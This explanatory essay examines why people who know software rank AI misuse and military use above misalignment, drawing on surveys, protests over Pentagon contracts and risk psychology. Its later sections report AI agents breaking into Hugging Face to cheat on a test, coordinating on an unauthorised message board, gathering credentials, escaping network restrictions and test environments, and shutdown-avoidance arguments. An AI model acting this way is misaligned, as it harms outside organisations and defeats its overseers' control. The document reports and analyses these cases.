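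People tend to judge how common a risk is by how easily they can recall examples. This shortcut should make misuse seem more common than misalignment, because anyone who works with computers can remember a phishing email. That impression is correct, since AI-assisted fraud is more common than dangerous misalignment. The shortcut would mislead only people who assume that the most common harm is also the most serious.

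Availability also predicts differences among technical people. A security engineer who investigates attacks should think of misuse more readily, and a developer who has watched a coding agent fake a test result should find misalignment easier to imagine. The Hugging Face break-in should have made misalignment easier for both to imagine. Researchers could have checked this by comparing how similar engineers ranked the two risks before and after the incident, if earlier surveys had included that question.

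### Harm that somebody meant

Harm from AI misuse may seem larger because someone causes it on purpose. In one experiment from Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske's 2013 paper *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, a company boss made an investment that cost his employees money. Participants thought the employees had suffered more if he had lost the money on purpose, although the loss was the same.

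In another experiment, participants saw a series of costs from a harmful event, which added up to about $2,900, and estimated the total. Those who believed the harm was unintended guessed about $2,750 on average, while those who believed it was deliberate guessed about $5,100. Paying people for accuracy didn't remove the effect. Ames and Fiske, who ran the original experiment, found the effect again in 2015, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Similarly, in a 2008 study by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, participants said electric shocks hurt more if they thought another person had chosen to give them.

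People also seem to group hazards by intent. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar various hazards were. Participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings for qualities such as dread were very different from theirs. Someone who thinks this way might group an AI-assisted cyberattack with crime and a misaligned AI with industrial accidents, even if both did the same damage.

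The effect isn't large enough to explain the whole ranking. People who thought the harm was deliberate gave estimates less than twice as high as the others did, so intent alone couldn't make a fraud seem worse than a catastrophe that killed millions. Intent could determine which risk ranks higher when the expected damage is similar. The experiments also measured how people judge harm that has already happened, whereas AI surveys are mostly about the future.

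For misalignment, the prediction depends on whether people think an AI can have intentions. Someone who believes a system deceived its overseers on purpose may blame it as they would a criminal. An engineer who sees the same behaviour as a fault in training would probably judge it as an accident. If so, the same incident should seem more serious when a report describes it as "scheming" than as the result of a badly chosen reward.

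A related experiment suggests that knowledge changes how people react to human-like machines. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use an AI financial adviser designed to seem more or less human. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more and so saw less risk in following its advice. But participants who knew a lot about finance saw more risk when the adviser seemed more human-like. The experiment measured knowledge of finance, not software, and the risk was losing money on bad advice, so the result only hints at how engineers might respond to an AI that seems to have intentions.

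### Things that seem far away

Misalignment can also seem remote, because its worst forms are in the future and may never happen. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about such *psychologically distant* events abstractly, in terms of why they matter, and about near events concretely, in terms of how they would happen.

In an early experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, Israeli students considered university assignments that varied in interest and difficulty. They cared more about how easy the work would be when it was a week away, and more about whether the topic was interesting when it was about two months away.

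The theory doesn't clearly predict that people worry less about distant risks. In a later study, Trope, Liberman and Michael Sagristano found that people choosing among bets for the distant future gave more weight to the size of the prize and less to the odds. By the same logic, a distant AI catastrophe should seem frightening because the stakes are enormous, and doubts about how it would happen should grow as it comes closer. People who expect advanced AI late in the century would then worry more about misalignment than people who expect it soon, which seems unlikely.

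The evidence for the theory is also disputed. A 2015 meta-analysis by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues found that distance had a medium-sized average effect on abstract thinking. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, and found that most of the evidence disappeared. Psychological distance is therefore a weak explanation for anyone's ranking.

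People do seem to worry more about present harms from AI than distant ones. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants from the US and the UK. According to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities, participants were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about speculative threats to humanity. This fits the idea that people discount distant dangers, but participants may equally have thought those dangers were less likely.

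Reading dramatic warnings about the future didn't lower people's concern about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from current problems. In the Clearer Thinking study, too, one worry about AI didn't seem to displace another.

### How a risk changes as people talk about it

Most people learn about AI incidents from someone else's account. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor. They proposed that news organisations, officials, campaigners and friends can make a risk seem larger or smaller when they pass on information about it, and that the public's reaction can do further damage, for instance by ruining an industry.

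The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody immediately but greatly harmed the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people took it as a warning of future accidents, so the death toll was a poor guide to its effect.

The 1988 paper proposed a framework but reported no experiment. In 1992, Ortwin Renn and colleagues examined 128 hazardous events and found that public reactions were more closely related to how many people were exposed than to how much harm resulted. In a more direct test in 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues gave articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, to the first person in each chain of ten, who told the second, who told the third, and so on. The message became shorter and less accurate as people passed it on, and they changed it to fit what they already believed.

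If the same thing happens to stories about misalignment, listeners who expect AI dangers to involve criminals will turn them into stories about misuse. Steven Byrnes seems to have seen this happen with newcomers, who kept mistaking misalignment for misuse. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good test because its damage was limited, so its effect on opinion should depend on whether people retell it as a warning about future systems or as a story about a careless company.

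Engineers also regularly receive security bulletins and breach reports, which are mostly about attackers. This should amplify the perceived risk of misuse more for engineers than for the public, although the same channels can carry detailed accounts of a misaligned agent. The framework allows a signal to grow or shrink at every station, so it can explain almost any result afterwards. To test it on engineers, researchers would need to predict which stories engineers' news sources will amplify.

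### What recent studies leave untested

Most recent research on attitudes to AI measures how worried people are without testing why. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found that familiarity, trust and privacy influence how risky people think AI is. It also found little systematic research on how those perceptions form. Artificial narrow intelligence is AI built for particular tasks, so the review contains little about misalignment in more general systems.

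Some of the differences in how much people worry about AI may come from a general tendency to worry. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29.1% of the sample. People who were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious. If engineers are calmer than average, that might explain why they worry less about AI overall, but it wouldn't explain why they rank misuse above misalignment.

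*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) had participants rate 12 named risks and then ten realistic AI applications whose risks the researchers left unstated. Misuse was one of the named risks, but the researchers gave it no scenario because they thought it too broad to fit a single application. The study therefore can't show whether concrete examples make people fear misuse more or less, which could change where they rank it.

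In the Italian survey, Carbone and colleagues asked IT workers and others how much at risk they were from cybersecurity threats compared with people of the same age and IT skill, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). IT workers averaged −1.12 and the rest −0.56. Most people can't be safer than others just like them, so IT workers seem to be more overconfident about digital dangers, although some of them may be more careful.

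This overconfidence could affect how engineers rate both misuse and misalignment. An engineer might feel safe from phishing and still rate it as a serious danger to everyone else. The same engineer might assume that a competent team, such as their own, would notice an AI system going wrong, and so see misalignment as a problem only for careless developers. The survey asked about personal risk from ordinary cyber threats, so it can't show whether engineers reason about misalignment this way.

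## Why does military use stand out?

Military use of AI stands out because it gives technical people a specific decision to oppose. Many of them distrust armed forces, and they can protest or resign when their employer signs a military contract. Few reject all military uses of AI, and most are comfortable with using it for supply chains and disaster relief. They object most to weapons that kill without a human decision, partly because they fear losing control of machines.

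Technically literate people don't always have military AI in mind. The University College London survey had no weapons category for its free-text answers, so military use probably wasn't what most AI researchers thought of first. It becomes prominent when a survey includes a direct question about it, or when a company makes a deal with the Pentagon.

### The line at killing without a human decision

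*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Each was asked about two of three kinds of military work and rated their support for other researchers doing each one, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it on.

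| Military work | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Of the researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid it themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% made up 31% of all the researchers, which implies that about three quarters opposed such work at least somewhat.

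In the survey, 68% of the same respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, under a definition that included making systems better at following their operators' intentions, though they rated "value alignment" as less important than the US public had in an earlier survey. But Zhang and colleagues never asked them to weigh autonomous weapons against misalignment, so the strength of their opposition to the weapons is little evidence of how they rank the two.

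Software engineers, who are closer to technically literate non-specialists, made a similar distinction. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,178 of them in 2021. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Strikes that an AI recommends and a human approves also caused significant concern. The engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as shooting down unmanned weapons and optimising supply chains.

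RAND's sample included staff of defence contractors, who are presumably comfortable with military work, and only about 1% of those invited replied. The survey is still one of the few on this subject to reach many engineers who weren't selected for working on AI.

### Would they work for the Pentagon?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 people with AI skills at US companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Sixty percent named engineering as one of their main activities. About 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% were extremely negative, according to a later CSET article.

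Both halves of the report's title come from respondents. One gave "cool projects" as the best reason for taking Pentagon money, and another gave the murderous war machine as a reason for refusing it. More typical supporters mentioned protecting their country or working on interesting problems. Of the people who gave a reason for refusing, 59% mentioned harm. One respondent worried about mistakes rather than malice, fearing officials who don't understand "the potential and limits of AI".

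In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one invented contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the US, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about building augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. A headset is very different from an autonomous weapon, so the word "battlefield" alone seems to have put people off. But only 19 people read the headset version, so the 42% represents eight people.

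Aiken and colleagues got replies from about 4% of the people they emailed. They also tried an invitation that didn't mention national defence, and the response rate didn't discernibly change, which is some reassurance that people with strong feelings about the military weren't heavily overrepresented. A bigger problem is that all three surveys predate ChatGPT, and none can show what engineers think after the events of 2026.

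### Researchers trust the military less than the public does

Zhang and colleagues asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the US gave the US military 0.73. The US public had given it 1.56 in 2018, which made it one of the public's most trusted institutions. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. Some of the researchers in the US had first studied in other countries, so nationality may explain part of the gap in trust in the military. Aiken and colleagues also found that AI professionals trusted the US military less than the public did, although they had more trust in the US government generally.

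This difference matters because whether a system is misused depends on who uses it. A person who trusts the army may see a targeting system as a tool in responsible hands, while an engineer who doesn't will expect the same system to be misused. Low trust could therefore lead technical people to rank misuse higher, even if they agree with others about what the technology can do.

However, people don't have to distrust the military to oppose autonomous weapons. The US public trusts its soldiers, but in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% of 1,976 US adults said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Three quarters said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

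### From Project Maven to the Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software to identify objects in drone footage, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 Google employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports roughly 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations. Google let the contract expire in March 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. Among the researchers Zhang's team surveyed that autumn, 59% supported the withdrawal and 9% opposed it.

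The protest spread beyond Google. Tech workers also petitioned IBM, Microsoft and Amazon (Fortune, 2018). Some Microsoft employees called on their company to drop its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but Microsoft went ahead and won it. Maven continued because the data analysis company Palantir took over Google's part. Military leaders have since credited the project with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In February 2025, Google removed its promise about weapons from its published principles.

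A year later the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that a commercial company shouldn't dictate how the military uses its products during a war or preparations for one, and gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", which threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which also had stated limits. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

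Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked both companies to keep refusing permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The number of signatures rose quickly:

- An early count in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* was 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI.
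- On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google.
- By 10 March it had nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).
- TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, which is undated, puts it at nearly a thousand.

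In April, while Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that they spoke up because, as people who work on AI, they know such systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", which covers both misuse and error. Google signed anyway, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had about a thousand signatures a week later, too late to stop the deal.

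### How much a signature reveals

Google employs well over 100,000 people, so the signers were a small, self-selected minority. Most of their colleagues may have disagreed with them or never seen the letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some staff didn't know it existed. Fear also kept the numbers down. The Next Web reports that a third of the people who signed the April letter asked to stay anonymous in case of retaliation. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and a crackdown on internal communication had made organising harder. The fall from 4,000 signatures in 2018 to about a thousand in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that engineers care less than they did.

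A signature also shows what someone will act on, which can differ from what they think most likely or most serious. One example is Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had studied why AI systems might seek power, a central part of the case that misalignment is dangerous. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending months trying to stop the Pentagon deal. He gathered about 250 signatures for a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and used his holiday to write 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. He quit when Google signed. A survey of resignations would count him as someone who put military use first, although he had spent years on misalignment.

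Turner also found that not everyone concerned about AI was thinking about its military use. He was at a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI the morning he read about the Pentagon's ultimatum, and he expected some of the other attendees to be discussing it. He writes that nobody else brought it up. This is one man's recollection of a large event, but the attendees had professional reasons to care about the ultimatum.

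### Maven in the Iran war

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, which helped pick targets for the air campaign, is the project that Google's employees had refused to work on eight years earlier.

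One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports cited by Newsweek, US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Turner points out that Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played.

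These accounts would put Minab in different categories. If the database still listed the building as a military site, the software could have processed the record correctly and still sent a missile to a school, because people had failed to update a file. If officers approved the target because they trusted the system too much, the strike was a case of careless use. If the pace of a thousand strikes a day left nobody time to check, the cause was structural. None of the published explanations involves an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. Whatever the investigation finds, the strike can make AI seem dangerous in people's hands, because most people will remember that AI was involved and that children died.

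### Does precedent explain the opposition?

Everyone knows that armies kill people, but someone who doubts that misalignment could do so can ask for an example. The steps that lead from military AI to a death are also easy to follow: software marks a building, an officer approves the strike and an aircraft fires. People tend to think a danger is more common when examples come to mind easily, so Maven and Minab should make military use seem more pressing than misalignment.

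The timing of the protests fits this explanation only loosely. "We Will Not Be Divided" grew from about 200 signatures to nearly 900 in the two weeks when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI made its deal and the war began. Any of these could have moved people to sign. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes similar letters from workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, and gives both the Iran strikes and the ban on Anthropic as background.

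The surveys fit this explanation less well. In 2019, researchers were most opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, which they had seen little or nothing of in action, and least opposed to logistics, which armies have always had. If vivid examples drove their views, surveillance should have alarmed them more than it did, since the American programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 were still recent. Some of the 2026 protesters were also thinking about the future. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He objected that contracts signed now would set the terms for more capable systems later. People who worry about misalignment argue in much the same way.

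Precedent probably explains why military use gets attention at particular moments better than it explains why people oppose it.

### Someone to hold responsible

People tend to judge harm as worse when somebody meant it. Military use involves deliberate choices by identifiable people, such as the parties to a contract or the commander who orders a strike, while in the usual story of misalignment nobody chose the harm. Low trust in the military should strengthen this effect, because many researchers already suspect the person giving the order.

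But this explanation doesn't fit well with attitudes to autonomous weapons. If people mainly feared the person giving orders, they should find a strike that an officer approves at least as troubling as one that a machine carries out alone. RAND's engineers objected most strongly to the machine acting alone. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found the same pattern among the public. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries on how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. In every country, support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and lowest for the fully autonomous lethal system.

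One answer is that people still fear the commander when a weapon is autonomous, and the autonomy makes the commander harder to blame. In 2018 thousands of people in AI, including the founders of DeepMind, signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner quotes its warning that machines would take lives for which "others—or nobody—will be culpable".

Another possibility is that people don't want a machine to act without supervision when lives are at stake, a worry that has much in common with the fear of losing control. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who signed the April letter, seems to have had both concerns. She told Bloomberg that AI agents were especially concerning because of how independent they can become, and compared supplying them to the military to handing over a powerful tool while giving up control of its use. A pollster would probably classify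 her answer as concern about misuse. When pollsters count opposition to autonomous weapons as fear of misuse, they may be including a good deal of fear about what machines do unsupervised.

### People who fear AI may still want armies to have it

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found the opposite, so opposition to military AI doesn't simply follow from fear of AI. Their survey, which Ipsos ran in January 2026, used seven-point scales throughout and measured perceived risk with four statements, about job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. After adjusting for other attitudes, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.45 for perceived benefit and 0.17 for "hawkishness", or readiness to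 accept military force.

The result even held for the autonomous lethal system, although the survey described a defensive one, which may have made it easier to accept.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a necessity. A respondent in Finland might think AI is dangerous but assume that Russia will use it, and conclude that Finland needs it too. There is some evidence for this in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, where people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. But people with little confidence in international rules and institutions were less supportive, when we would expect them to be more supportive if a threatening world made people want military AI.

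The other suggestion is that people who rate AI as risky are partly saying that it matters. They think the technology is powerful, and they want their army to have powerful technology. Jungherr and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. It is also possible that some people give high ratings to whatever they are shown. That habit would produce the pattern in the data, where support was higher among people who gave higher ratings for perceived risk, perceived benefit and confidence in international rules.

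These results are for the general public. The argument from necessity works only for someone who trusts their own side with the weapon, and an engineer might not. Aiken and colleagues found a similar split among AI professionals: 40% of those who already felt positive about Pentagon work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative.

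### Work that employees can refuse

For people inside AI companies, military use also raises concerns about their own part in the harm. Respondents in CSET's survey chose discomfort with how the Pentagon would use their work more often than any other drawback. The April letter argued that Google had to reject all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise happen without employees' knowledge. An isolated classified network has no connection to Google, so the company can't see what anyone asks the model to do. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that things he had pushed to improve might now harm people without enough oversight.

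Liguori's resignation in October 2026 followed this reasoning. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about its contract with Israel. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. Fortune reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left over that company's deal in March.

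Biddle contrasts Liguori with a wave of researchers who quit because AI might someday turn against humanity. Those other resignations are a problem for the idea that only military work can make people feel complicit. Someone who trains frontier models and believes they could escape human control is also helping to cause the harm they fear, and can also leave. But a military contract is a dated document that employees can ask management not to sign, which is much easier than petitioning against a goal that a model may or may not have learned.

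Complicity explains protests better than it explains attitudes. Most of the Americans in ITIF's survey wanted a human to make the final decision, even though they had no contract to refuse. Engineers' opinions also don't seem to depend much on whether their employer does military work. RAND compared Silicon Valley staff, defence contractors' staff and graduates of leading computer science departments, and found more similarities than differences in their views on military AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). A web developer at a bank may dislike autonomous weapons as much as someone at DeepMind does, but will probably think about them less often.

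## Why does misalignment seem implausible to people who know software?

Many people who know software doubt that misalignment is dangerous because their experience with ordinary programs leads them to expect that AI will remain a tool engineers can test, correct and switch off. Modern AI fits this expectation less well because training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote or wanted, and in 2026 such behaviour led to real break-ins. People found and stopped the problem in the best-documented cases, so it is still reasonable to question whether misalignment could lead to a permanent loss of control.

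Nearly all the evidence about the doubters' reasons comes from AI researchers. Other engineers may have different reasons.

### The tool view and the agent view

When Field surveyed 111 AI experts, their beliefs tended to form two clusters. In the *tool view*, future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. In the *agent view*, advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts who leaned towards the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner.

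The experts rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns show average ratings:

| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
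| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

People in industry, the closest group to engineers in this survey, agreed most that AI will be a tool. But on average they leaned against the claim about turning AIs off and towards expecting self-preservation drives. They don't seem to accept all the beliefs that make up the tool view. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many people could still mix the two views.

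The industry group is also very small. Its 16.3% share would be 18 people out of 111, but the published shares for the four career groups all fit whole numbers of people if only 86 answered that question. There would then be 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. If one person in a group of 14 changed an answer from 3 to 5, the average would rise by 0.14.

### Do the doubters just not know the arguments?

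Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. The main evidence concerns *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. There was a smaller gap for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that different goals lead to similar sub-goals. Of those who knew it, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

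These gaps are based on very few people. About 23% of the experts knew scalable oversight at least fairly well. If everyone answered, that is 26 people, and the 15% is four of them. The safety researchers, who rejected the statement almost unanimously, were probably among the 26. Leaving out eight people who knew the idea and disagreed would raise the 15% to 22%, and chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap in a group of 18.

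The correlations are weak too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The survey can't show which one causes the other. Reading about misalignment may persuade people, or people who think it is silly may not bother to read about it. Field also gave participants short passages to read, but their opinions hardly changed.

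Among the experts in Field's study, 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of it, which makes the experts look more ignorant than they were. The alignment problem itself was better known, as 47% knew it fairly well or better and 33% had at most heard of it.

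Specialists often don't know a term. Of the same experts, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model in machine learning. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name, since about half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

### What researchers told an interviewer in 2022

Field based the survey's statements partly on transcripts of interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The largest group was PhD students, and only three were software engineers.

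Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive that a company had told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates first asked whether it would fail to do exactly what its designers intended and whether that would be dangerous, then whether it would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, for example by sending its human overseers a memo that left out the bad news.

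For each argument, 55 of the 97 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Many wavered. At least 18 people called the argument about designers' intentions both valid and invalid before the interview was over. Those who rejected it gave several common reasons:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Human beings also fail to do what others want, and society copes.
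- Companies will test their systems and fix the faults before releasing them.
- Nobody will give an AI an objective that leads to this kind of trouble.
- An AI doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be safe enough.

People who rejected the argument about shutdown mostly said that designers would avoid giving an AI system an incentive to resist being shut down, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

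When discussing these arguments, 17 researchers said misuse worried them more than misalignment, and 11 said other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Gates had no standard question comparing misuse with misalignment, so these 17 raised the comparison themselves, and more might have agreed if asked. The counts are rough because one person did most of the transcript coding and nobody checked all of it.

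The kind of technical work people did seems to have mattered. Nearly 60% of researchers in computer vision and in language processing never called the argument about designers' intentions valid, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning, though each group had fewer than about 20 people. One guess at the reason is that someone who trains agents by reward has probably seen one find an unwanted way to score, while a program that labels photographs does nothing that looks like pursuing a goal.

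Gates's results also count against the idea that doubters simply haven't heard the arguments. People who had heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to find the argument valid, and 30 of the 55 who called it valid had not heard of the field. Some of those who didn't want to work on the problem said they would need to see examples of it in current systems, and there were few dramatic examples in 2022.

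### The examples that arrived in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and stole material to cheat on a hacking test. The attack was much bigger than it first seemed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

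OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the models' behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The test contained 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board were among them.

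An engineer could easily have taken the Hugging Face incident for an ordinary cyberattack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company itself first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and only later as the result of misaligned strategies. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider it the first real-world case of loss of control. Because the loss of control was temporary, it doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition.

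On 20 September another OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It had already announced a slowdown in August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two grounds for concern, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. The second would be worrying even if the model always obeyed. The evidence about misalignment is what the models did, rather than the pause, which shows what OpenAI's managers fear or want to be seen to fear.

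These events involve more than one company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### "Software does what it is told"

A computer carries out its instructions exactly, so when a program does harm, a programmer can usually trace it to a line of code that somebody wrote or a request that somebody made. People who apply this reasoning to AI conclude that a harmful system was either badly built or misused, and they see misalignment as just a new word for a bug.

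Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, reasoned similarly about the July break-in. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated but not gone rogue, and that letting it get so far was probably "slightly reckless".

The computers did what they were told only in the sense that they multiplied the model's numbers as programmed. Training had set those numbers, and no programmer had chosen the behaviour they would produce. The behaviour also didn't match what OpenAI had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another firm was clearly off limits as a way of solving the problem.

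OpenAI's investigation weakens the view that the agents were only following instructions. Many of them kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the right answer. They had read online that the test also checked how a solver reached the answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents were trying to meet a requirement that they had inferred and nobody had given them.

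OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that led to the model, and that training then reinforced it. Gates's interviewees who trusted designers to choose a harmless objective assumed that designers can tell what an objective will reward. OpenAI has many people working on this problem, and they still didn't foresee that their objective would reward cheating.

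Woodward's description is partly right, because the attack began as an attempt to pass a test that people had set. Safety researchers can agree with that, since their argument doesn't require an AI that turns against its makers. The disagreement is about what to blame. People who blame the company's carelessness will probably worry more about careless people, while those who blame the training will worry more about the next model.

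### "It has no drives of its own"

Animals try to survive because evolution removed the ones that didn't. A language model has no such ancestry and no body to protect, and between requests it does nothing. An engineer who has read the code that runs a model can confirm that no variable in it represents ambition. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

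The usual reply is that a system doesn't need a drive to behave as if it had one. A chess program protects its queen because keeping it makes the game easier to win. Instrumental convergence is the same argument applied to staying switched on and gathering resources.

OpenAI reports that in July some of the agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts about resources. It isn't evidence of self-preservation, and OpenAI's summary describes no agent trying to avoid being shut down. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part, one of them saying the hacking was "clearly unethical".

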